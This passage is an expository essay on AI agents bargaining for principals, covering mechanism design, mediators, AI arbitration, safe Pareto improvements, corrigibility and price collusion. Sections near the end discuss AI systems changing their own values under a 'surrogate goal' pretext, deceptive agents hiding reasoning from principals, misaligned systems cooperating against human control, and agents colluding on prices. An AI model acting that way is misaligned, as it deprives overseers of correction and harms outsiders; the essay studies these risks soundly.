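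In his example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot always divides the cake equally, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer the second plan, which amounts to a bet. A robot with fixed weights cannot carry out this plan, and leaves at least one owner expecting less than 27.

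More generally, Critch showed that a policy is efficient only if, at each step, the machine chooses the action that maximises

w₁ · P₁(o | a) · E₁[U₁] + w₂ · P₂(o | a) · E₂[U₂]

for some pair of starting weights, w₁ and w₂. P₁(o | a) is the probability that owner 1's beliefs gave to everything the machine has observed so far, given the actions it took. E₁[U₁] is the payoff that owner 1 would expect, by its own beliefs, from the action under consideration. The terms for owner 2 work the same way. If the robot starts with equal weights and sees red, giving Alice the whole cake scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, sharing it scores 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 20 = 20, and giving it to Bob scores 0.1 × 30 = 3.

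Over time, the machine gives more weight to the owner whose beliefs better predict what it observes. Suppose that each day Alice assigns a 60% chance to what the machine then observes, while Bob assigns it 50%. Her weight relative to his grows by a factor of 1.2 a day. If they start equal, she has 86% of the weight after 10 days and more than 99% after 30. Bob then has almost no influence over a machine he half owns, even though he was right to sign the contract given what he believed.

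"Efficient" here means efficient according to each owner's beliefs, and Alice and Bob can't both be right about the cake. An outsider who considers red and green equally likely would expect each of them to get 15 from the bet, compared with 20 from sharing. The bet appeals to them because each is so confident, and such confidence also leads two drivers to crash in Chicken. When the owners share beliefs, the weights never change, and the fixed weighted sum is efficient.

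Joint owners must still bargain over w₁ and w₂, the influence each side starts with, because a machine that serves only Alice also counts as efficient. Critch points out that an owner might seek a larger weight by exaggerating how well it could do alone, and might also misreport its beliefs. His theorem avoids this problem by assuming that each owner already knows what the other believes.

### Will the parties tell it the truth?

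Any mediator that has to ask principals what they want gives them a reason to lie. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that this limits what even a perfectly honest and competent mediator can achieve. They considered a seller with one object and a buyer who might want it. Each knows what the object is worth to them, but only the probabilities of what it is worth to the other. If their possible values form continuous ranges that overlap, no scheme can do all of the following:

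- transfer the object whenever the buyer values it more, and only then
- make honesty each side's best policy if the other side is honest
- leave each side, whatever its value, expecting to do at least as well as by refusing to take part
- work without money from outside

An example from Manea and Maskin's *Withholding and Damage in Bayesian Trade Mechanisms* shows why. The buyer values the object at either 1 or 4. The seller values it at either 3 or some amount between 0 and 1, such as 0.5. All the values are equally likely. A sale is worthwhile unless the seller's value is 3 and the buyer's is 1.

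Suppose a mediator asks for both values and arranges every worthwhile sale. A buyer with a value of 1 gets the object half the time, so he will pay at most 0.5 on average. A buyer with a value of 4 could claim that it was 1, which would give him the object half the time for an average payment of 0.5 and leave him with a gain of 1.5. To keep him honest, the mediator must let him gain at least that much, so it can charge him at most 2.5. The same reasoning applies to the seller, who is tempted to claim a high value:

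| True value | How often a sale takes place | Average payment |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer, 1 | Half the time | Pays at most 0.5 |
| Buyer, 4 | Always | Pays at most 2.5 |
| Seller, 3 | Half the time | Must receive at least 1.5 |
| Seller, 0.5 | Always | Must receive at least 1.75 |

On average, the buyer pays at most 1.5 and the seller must receive at least 1.625, so the mediator is short by 0.125. Without outside money, it has to give up some worthwhile sales. According to Manea and Maskin's formula, the best scheme completes only 80% of the sales between a buyer with a value of 1 and a seller with a value of 0.5. A buyer with a value of 4 is then less tempted to claim a value of 1.

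The loss in this example is only 2% of the possible gains, but it can be larger. Myerson and Satterthwaite consider a buyer and a seller whose values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Arranging every worthwhile sale would take a subsidy of at least 1/6, which equals the expected gains from those sales. The best scheme without a subsidy completes a sale only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. It misses 44% of the worthwhile sales but still achieves 84% of the possible gains, because the sales it misses are the least valuable ones.

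A simple game does just as well. The buyer and seller name prices at the same time, and if the buyer's price is higher, they trade at the average of the two. In one equilibrium, a seller with value v asks for 2v/3 + 1/4 and a buyer with value v offers 2v/3 + 1/12. If the object is worth 0.4 to the seller and 0.6 to the buyer, the seller asks for about 0.52 and the buyer offers about 0.48, so they don't trade, even though a trade could have helped both.

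A more intelligent mediator can't rescue such deals by finding better rules. For any equilibrium of any bargaining game, a mediator could ask both sides for their values, work out what each would have done in that equilibrium, and carry out the result. Neither side would gain by lying, because the mediator already bluffs for them. So if no scheme in which both sides report honestly can secure every worthwhile trade, no other form of bargaining can either.

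The theorem has exceptions. If the seller's value can only be 1 or 4 and the buyer's can only be 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 secures every worthwhile sale and gives nobody a reason to lie. A fixed price also works if the seller's highest possible value is below the buyer's lowest, because any price between those two values suits both sides. This second exception could apply to a settlement that both sides are sure to prefer to war, but they would still have to agree on its terms.

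*Efficient Bilateral Trade* lists other ways around the limit. The inefficiency tends to vanish as the number of buyers and sellers grows, and an uninformed third party can sometimes make efficient trade possible by covering any shortfall. Manea and Maskin add that dividing ownership of the object between the two sides can also help, but destroying some of the payments never does. In token games, by contrast, burning money sometimes makes an improvement possible.

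A mediator could also try to verify what the parties want, for example by asking to read their AI agents' instructions. But a principal who expects this can write a false walk-away price into the instructions, so the mediator would also need evidence from outside the agent, such as accounts or competing offers.

### Keeping secrets, and why privacy can encourage honesty

A mediator that learns each side's walk-away price knows what the other side would most like to know. The American Arbitration Association promises to keep cases confidential and to limit the AI system's access to case data. Cryptography can provide a stronger guarantee, because some protocols let several parties compute a result from their private inputs without revealing them to anyone.

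However, the result itself can reveal a secret. Suppose a buyer in the game with two prices offers 0.7 and the sale goes through at 0.6. The seller must have asked for 0.5. If the seller follows the equilibrium strategy, the object is worth 0.375 to her, and the buyer will know this the next time they deal.

With many players, a mediator can limit what its results reveal, and this also makes honesty more attractive. *Robust Mediators in Large Games* (Kearns, Pai and colleagues, 2015) studies mediators that collect reports and suggest an action to each player, as a navigation app suggests routes. These are advisers in the terms used earlier, since the players may ignore the suggestions. If such a mediator computes an equilibrium from the reports and tells each player their part in it, a single false or missing report could lead it to a completely different equilibrium. A driver might then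 lie about her destination to keep others off her road.

Their solution is to make sure that no player's report has much effect on what the mediator suggests to everyone else. They call this joint differential privacy. For any player i, any two reports t and t′ that i might make, and any set S of possible suggestions to the other players,

Pr(suggestions to the others are in S, if i reports t) ≤ e^ε · Pr(suggestions to the others are in S, if i reports t′) + δ

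where ε and δ are small numbers. If ε is 0.1 and δ is negligible, changing one report can make any pattern of suggestions to the others at most about 11% more likely. The suggestion to player i can still depend on i's own report as much as necessary.

A player who lies therefore hardly changes what the others do. An honest report gets the player a suggestion close to the best response to the others' actions, so the player can gain very little by lying or staying out. The possible gain shrinks towards zero as the number of players grows. Unlike Myerson and Satterthwaite's traders, the players don't need to know how likely the various preferences are, and neither does the mediator.

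Whether a mediator must be able to verify players' reports depends on the game. In congestion games, where each player's payoff depends on how many others choose the same road or other resource, the mediator can accept reports without verification. For large games in general, Kearns and colleagues require a "strong" mediator, which players can decline to use but cannot lie to.

Kearns and colleagues' mediator does not overturn the limit on bilateral trade. It finds an approximate equilibrium of the existing game, but its designer can't choose which one, and it may be a poor one. Kearns and colleagues also show that strong guarantees of total welfare would require an infeasible amount of computation. Above all, the method requires a game in which no player's action has much effect on any other player's payoff. Thousands of shopping agents in a market could meet that condition, but two states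 in a crisis or two firms in a lawsuit would not.

### Being able to leave

A right to leave gives a party little protection if it ends too early or if the alternative is bad. A respondent has ten business days to accept the American Arbitration Association's AI-led process. A respondent who declines but has already signed a contract requiring arbitration by the association goes to its traditional arbitration instead. After both sides accept, neither can withdraw alone. The case leaves the process only if both agree, if it turns out to involve more than two parties, or if the association decides that it is unsuitable.

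After the award, either side has ten business days to ask for clerical or calculation errors to be corrected, but the human arbitrator cannot reconsider the decision. The parties can instead agree at the start that the award will be only advisory.

Parties can challenge an award in court, but only in limited circumstances. The Quebec court annulled the award because of how the arbitrator reached it, and held that an error of law would not have been enough. In England, as Mayer Brown explains, a party alleging a serious irregularity must show that the arbitrator might well have decided differently without it. A party that could have spotted an opponent's invented citation during the case may lose the right to object later. French law allows only a natural person to serve as an arbitrator, so a party there could challenge an award that an AI system had in effect decided.

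The freedom to leave can also prevent worthwhile deals, as the example of the buyer and seller with four possible values shows. The mediator could arrange every worthwhile sale by paying the seller 0.125 less than the table requires. If the seller signs up before she learns what the object is worth to her, she expects to gain 0.5, and the buyer expects to gain 0.75. But if she then learns that it is worth 3 to her, she expects to lose 0.125 and would rather withdraw. If she can, the scheme fails, so the parties can secure every worthwhile deal only by giving up the right to leave before they know whether they will want to use it.

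Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the AI Arbitrator had not issued an award by March 2026, partly because both parties must agree to use it. Parties may become more willing to agree as they gain experience with AI. The American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026) reports that arbitration professionals who use AI regularly trust it more than those who don't, although this may be because people who already trust AI are more likely to use it.

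The association advertises cost savings of 35–45% and decisions that come 20–25% faster. It published similar figures in October 2025, before the launch, and attributed them to early testing. Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* reports that the association also projects a larger speedup of 40–50%, with a typical small case taking 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75. None of these figures measure how often the human arbitrators change the AI system's drafts, or whether claimants and respondents do equally well with equally strong cases.

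## Does the principal stay in control of an agent bound in this way?

A company that accepts AI-led arbitration cannot withdraw alone, even though nobody forced it to accept. Whether it is still in control depends on what "control" means. So far the word has meant how far an agent acts as its own principal prefers, which is how Sourbut and colleagues use it. People who worry about handing decisions to AI systems often mean something else. There are at least four possibilities:

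1. The agent has the same preferences as its principal.
2. The principal's payoff is protected, whatever the agent prefers.
3. The principal can intervene or cancel the arrangement.
4. The principal decides what the agent may concede.

Safe Pareto improvements and mediators do well on some of these and badly on others:

| | Same preferences | Protected payoff | Right to intervene or cancel | Say over concessions |
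|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Changed instructions** | No, by design | Yes, compared with default play, if the agents play as assumed | Not once bargaining starts | The principal sets limits and the agent does the rest |
| **Surrogate goal** | Yes, apart from the added goal | Yes, if threateners switch to the added goal | Cancelling sends threateners back to the real goal | The agent concedes as often as before |
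| **Renegotiation** | Yes | Yes, for any pair of default programs | Not once the programs are running | The principal chooses which fallbacks to accept |
| **Mediator** | The agent may, but the mediator follows its own rule | Depends on the rule | Until the agent delegates | The mediator's rule decides |

Renegotiation gives the principal the most say over concessions, because the principal can list the outcomes it would accept after a failure. In the Demand Game, the parliaments deliberately leave most of these decisions to their commissions. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) suggests placing this kind of discretion under a legal duty of loyalty, and training agents to be unsure of their principal's goals so that they ask when an instruction is unclear. The timing of the question would matter in the Demand Game, because the arrangement works only if the commission keeps acting as though an unarmed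 dispute were as bad as war, and a commission that stopped halfway to ask would learn that it isn't.

### Low alignment and better results

The first two senses of control can come apart completely. The commissions' score of 0.44 for individual alignment shows this. Neither Sourbut and colleagues nor Oesterheld and Conitzer make this calculation, but it is short. These are the payoffs for Aliceland in the four unarmed outcomes:

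| | Both demand | Only Aliceland demands | Only Bobbesia demands | Both refrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Real payoff** | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| **Payoff the commission pursues** | -3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| **Real payoff minus its average (1)** | 0 | 1 | -1 | 0 |
| **Commission's payoff minus its average (0)** | -3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The last two rows have Euclidean lengths of √2 and √14. Dividing each row by its length gives (0, 0.71, -0.71, 0) for the parliament and (-0.80, 0.53, 0, 0.27) for the commission. These lists are 1.12 apart, so the score is 1 - ½ × 1.12 = 0.44. The 2021 conference version of Oesterheld and Conitzer's paper sets the payoff from war at -5 instead of -3, which lowers the score to 0.39.

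The worst result Aliceland can get from the two commissions' bargaining improves from -3 to 0. Yet the commission's alignment score falls as the arrangement becomes more valuable. If each country lost 100 in a war, the new instructions would leave each of them 101 better off whenever there would have been a war, but the score would be only 0.30.

In this game, the part of Sourbut and colleagues' bound on lost welfare that depends on alignment is about 3.2. The bound is correct but isn't useful to the parliaments, because the two countries' average payoff is 1 in all four unarmed outcomes and nothing the commissions do can lower it.

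As its designers intended, the measure gives a score of 1 only to an agent with exactly its principal's preferences. It counts every outcome, including those that competent agents would avoid, because the designers measure competence separately. The score therefore depends on which outcomes belong to the game. If the commission kept the real payoffs everywhere except in an unarmed clash, it would score 0.87 over all 16 outcomes of the Demand Game.

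A more important limitation is that Sourbut and colleagues do not focus on how principals respond to each other's choice of agents. Changing the instructions works because both sides do it, so each commission bargains with a rival that is also strongly averse to a clash. A score that compares one agent with one principal leaves out this interaction.

Still, the low score points to a real disagreement. If Bobbesia's commission is certain to demand the desert, Aliceland's commission refrains, even though Aliceland would get 1 by demanding it too and 0 by refraining. The renegotiation programs of DiGiovanni and colleagues avoid this conflict because they leave everyone's payoffs unchanged, so an agent with such a program can keep a score of 1. Low alignment therefore results from one way of building an SPI, and principals can avoid it if their agents can read each other's programs.

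### A promise that the principal can take back

Aliceland's parliament will sometimes want to overrule its commission, because it knows an unarmed clash is worth 1 and giving way is worth 0. If both parliaments keep the right to overrule, both will order an unarmed demand, and the arrangement becomes the plain ban on armies that a confident parliament would refuse.

A parliament that can also lift its own ban on armies is much more dangerous, because an armed country gets 5 against an unarmed one, which gets -5. Suppose Bobbesia expects the equilibrium in which both commissions randomise, so that the new instructions raise its expected payoff from 3/4 to 1. If there is a probability r that Aliceland will secretly cancel and arm, Bobbesia's expected payoff is (1 - r) × 1 + r × (-5) = 1 - 6r. This is below 3/4 when r exceeds 1/24, so a 5% chance of betrayal would make Bobbesia refuse. Even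 a smaller chance breaks the guarantee, which is supposed to hold with certainty.

Keeping the option to withdraw a commitment can also invite tougher bargaining. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers an AI system that commits to demanding 60% of a resource, but would withdraw the commitment if it found that the other side had made an incompatible one. The other side could exploit this by demanding a lot. The first system may foresee this and make its commitment unconditional, and two systems that reason this way will clash.

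A promise that nobody can withdraw is easier to believe, but it binds the principal as well as the agent. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use" because it can support treaties and contracts, but can also enable extortion and brinkmanship and leave people with no recourse when the stakes are high. If Aliceland makes an unbreakable promise and then discovers that it wrote the wrong payoffs into its commission's instructions, the commission will still follow them.

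Safety researchers generally want the opposite property, corrigibility, which *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) defines as an agent's openness to correction, modification or shutdown by authorised humans. To a rival, each authorised human is someone who could make the agent break its promise. There may be several of them, because the developer, the company that deploys the agent, its operator and its user may all have a claim on its behaviour. A user who sincerely promises to leave an agent alone cannot stop the developer from updating the underlying model, so the rival needs assurances from everyone who can change the agent.

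*Trustworthy Agentic AI* distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate principals, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction, however malicious. The paper describes designing agents that are corrigible and still refuse misuse as an unsolved problem, so we cannot yet count on an agent that lets its principal shut it down but refuses an order to break a treaty. Even with such an agent, shutting it down during a negotiation may break the treaty.

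Most research on correctable agents considers a single agent, so it offers little help here. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) begins to extend one approach to two players. In that approach, the agent is unsure what its goals should be and believes that a human knows better, so it has a reason to let the human intervene. This deference could defeat the purpose of a surrogate goal. Once a rival has threatened to burn money, the principal would like the agent to stop caring about burnt money, and a deferential agent would agree.

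Principals can reduce the conflict between credibility and correction by limiting when they may cancel. Either side could be allowed to cancel before it learns anything about how the bargaining is going, and both would then return to the original game. This would leave the rival no worse off than under default play. If a principal can still cancel once it sees that it is losing, it can replay every negotiation that goes badly. Cancelling by mutual consent is safer for the two principals, since neither has to agree, but it may hurt someone outside the game, such as the bettor who bought a security from two drivers.

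Mediators raise the same difficulty. In Ivanov and colleagues' experiment, the players earned about twice as much when they had to delegate for all ten rounds as when they could leave after each one. Even a formal right to intervene may give the principal little control. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that kill switches and rollbacks may not work once an agent has taken an irreversible action, and signing a binding agreement may be such an action.

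### Can early rules lock a safe improvement out?

Binding an agent too early may also prevent its principal from using an SPI later. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls this SPI lock-out and says it could happen if someone's actions remove the other parties' reason to agree to an SPI, or if early AI systems leave their successors unable to carry one out. The Center expects advanced AI systems to use SPIs even without encouragement, but thinks this is "arguably not overwhelmingly likely", because an AI system or its human supervisor may first make a hasty commitment.

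For example, if a surrogate goal works only when an agent adopts it before making any demands, an agent that has already committed to a demand can no longer use it. The Center therefore plans to test whether current models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives, including when a user asks for such a commitment. It also hopes to write a checklist of warning signs for AI systems and their supervisors. It accepts that a checklist may not help much if most of the danger comes from a race to commit first, and that attempts to prevent lock-out could have large harmful side effects.

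The Center's advice so far fits well with keeping principals in control, since a principal that avoids hasty commitments keeps its options open, but its main illustration fits less well. Developers worried about misalignment might strictly forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then wiped out humanity, nobody could give approval, and the system could not adopt a surrogate goal. The Center suggests an exception for cases where the change is a surrogate goal and the system cannot possibly consult humans, and believes this would add very little risk of misalignment.

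There is a good case for keeping the ban without the exception. The system itself would have to judge whether a new value is only a surrogate goal and whether it has lost contact with all humans. A system that wanted to change its values for another reason could call the new value a surrogate goal, and an attacker could meet the second condition by cutting the system's communications. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* notes that capable agents may have reasons to resist changes to their goals, which makes corrigibility hard to guarantee, and lists restrictions that protect oversight among the practical safeguards. The ban is one such restriction, useful partly because anyone can tell whether the system has broken it. Surrogate goals can also have side effects, since some prompted language models changed their behaviour even when there was no threat.

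The exception would also have few benefits. In the Center's example, it takes effect only after every human principal is dead, although the system might still protect something they valued. By then the system would probably have made other bargaining commitments, and the Center thinks a surrogate goal may not work after such commitments are made.

Developers can keep the ban and prepare for threats by approving a surrogate goal in advance, while they can still test and withdraw it. They may not need to change the system's values, since a rule for responding to surrogate threats can be enough. Humans can review that rule before anyone relies on it.

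### An agent with aims of its own

All of this assumes the agent carries out its instructions. Economists who study principals and agents mostly ask how to deal with an agent that has its own preferences, for instance by limiting its choices or designing its pay. But Oesterheld and Conitzer set this question aside.

If the assumption is false, Aliceland may still have some protection. As long as neither commission can raise an army, Aliceland gets at least 0, whatever the commissioners want, whereas a war would leave it with -3. But the guarantee that Aliceland will do at least as well as it would have by default also requires both commissions to pursue the invented payoffs.

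Under this design, an agent can break the promise by giving too much weight to its principal's real preferences, which makes the arrangement less safe for the other side. Suppose Aliceland's commissioners give some weight to the country's real payoffs and the rest to the invented payoffs they were instructed to follow. With equal weights, they value an unarmed clash at ½ × 1 + ½ × (-3) = -1. They then demand the desert whenever they think Bobbesia's chance of demanding it is below 1/2, whereas commissioners who follow only the invented payoffs do so when it is below 1/4. If the real payoffs have more than 3/4 of the weight, the commissioners always demand the desert. Bobbesia then gets at most 1, even if it would have won 2 by default.

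Agents with hostile aims are worse. If each agent's preferences are the exact opposite of its principal's, then every outcome that is better for both agents is worse for both principals. Two such agents could write good renegotiation programs, and each successful renegotiation would hurt their principals. The theorems would still hold, but their guarantees would apply to the agents' payoffs rather than the principals'.

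The Center on Long-Term Risk says that a misaligned AI system has no clear reason to sabotage research on SPIs, since they are meant to benefit every party. For the same reason, an SPI could spare two misaligned systems the costs of fighting each other. Humans would also benefit if the fighting would have harmed them, which is the kind of catastrophe the Center wants to prevent. But if the fighting would mainly have weakened the two systems and made it easier for humans to regain control, the SPI might leave humans worse off.

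Invented payoffs also make disloyalty harder to detect. A commission that gives up the desert may be following its instructions to avoid a clash, or Bobbesia may have bribed it. Aliceland gets 0 in both cases, so the parliament would have to examine how the commission reached its decision, which a deceptive agent can hide. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) explains that deception can leave a principal unable to monitor its agent reliably or give it useful feedback. It adds that a principal may be liable for negligent supervision if it fails to supervise an agent that does wrong. A principal that gives up the right to intervene may therefore still be responsible for the consequences.

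### Who else pays?

A principal with perfect control over its agent can still use it to harm other people. A Pareto improvement leaves no player in the payoff table worse off, but it doesn't account for anyone else. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's story, the disputed desert is "sparsely populated", and the payoff table doesn't include the people who live there.

Suppose two landlords play the Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier, and cooperating means keeping rents high. A mediator that gets both to cooperate raises their combined payoff from 2 to 6. If the extra 4 comes from their tenants, there is no net gain. Some people may also be unable to afford a home at the higher rent, a further loss that benefits nobody. An experiment that measures cooperation by the players' total payoff would still count this mediator as a complete success.

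The United States government brought a case against RealPage, a Texas company that sells rent-setting software and allegedly served landlords as a third party in this way. The Justice Department, quoted by Common Dreams, said that competing landlords agreed to give RealPage private information about their rents and lease terms. The software used this information to recommend what each landlord should charge. According to National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*, the government also said that the software had features designed to limit rent cuts, and that RealPage hosted meetings where rival property managers shared sensitive information.

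RealPage and the government announced a settlement in November 2025. RealPage did not admit wrongdoing (Rico, Associated Press, 2025), so the settlement does not establish that the landlords colluded. WSOC-TV reports that a judge in North Carolina has approved it. RealPage must stop using competitors' sensitive non-public information to set rents and stop training its models on data from active leases, according to MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026). One critic quoted by Common Dreams objected that landlords can also fix prices using public data.

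RealPage's software made recommendations, so it was closer to an adviser than to a mediator that acts for the players. But like the best-informed mediator in Erdogan and colleagues' simulated markets, it allegedly received private information from every side. The government objected because the companies involved should have been competing. Whether parties can acceptably confide in a shared third party depends on whether they are settling a dispute or dividing up a market.

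Authorities may find it hard to tell the difference from results alone. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) points out that collusion depends on how sellers would react to each other, so high prices are not enough to prove it. In a cartel, if one seller cuts its price, the others must respond with cuts that make the first cut unprofitable. Competition law targets agreements between people, so it may also not cover AI agents that arrive at high prices without any agreement. SPIs and mediators should be easier to investigate than such silent collusion, since most of them rely on explicit conditional promises. For example, if a program cooperates only with copies of itself, its punishment for cheating is written in its code, which an investigator with access could read.

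Principals could also protect outsiders by treating them as players who take no actions but whose payoffs must not fall. This would allow the Demand Game's disarmament if the people in the desert prefer an unarmed dispute to a war, and it would forbid the landlords' deal. But someone would have to estimate the outsiders' payoffs, and an SPI becomes harder to find with each additional person it must not harm. A rougher test is to ask whether outsiders benefit when the parties fail to cooperate. War usually hurts bystanders, so they gain when two countries avoid it, but customers benefit from a price war and lose when two sellers avoid one.
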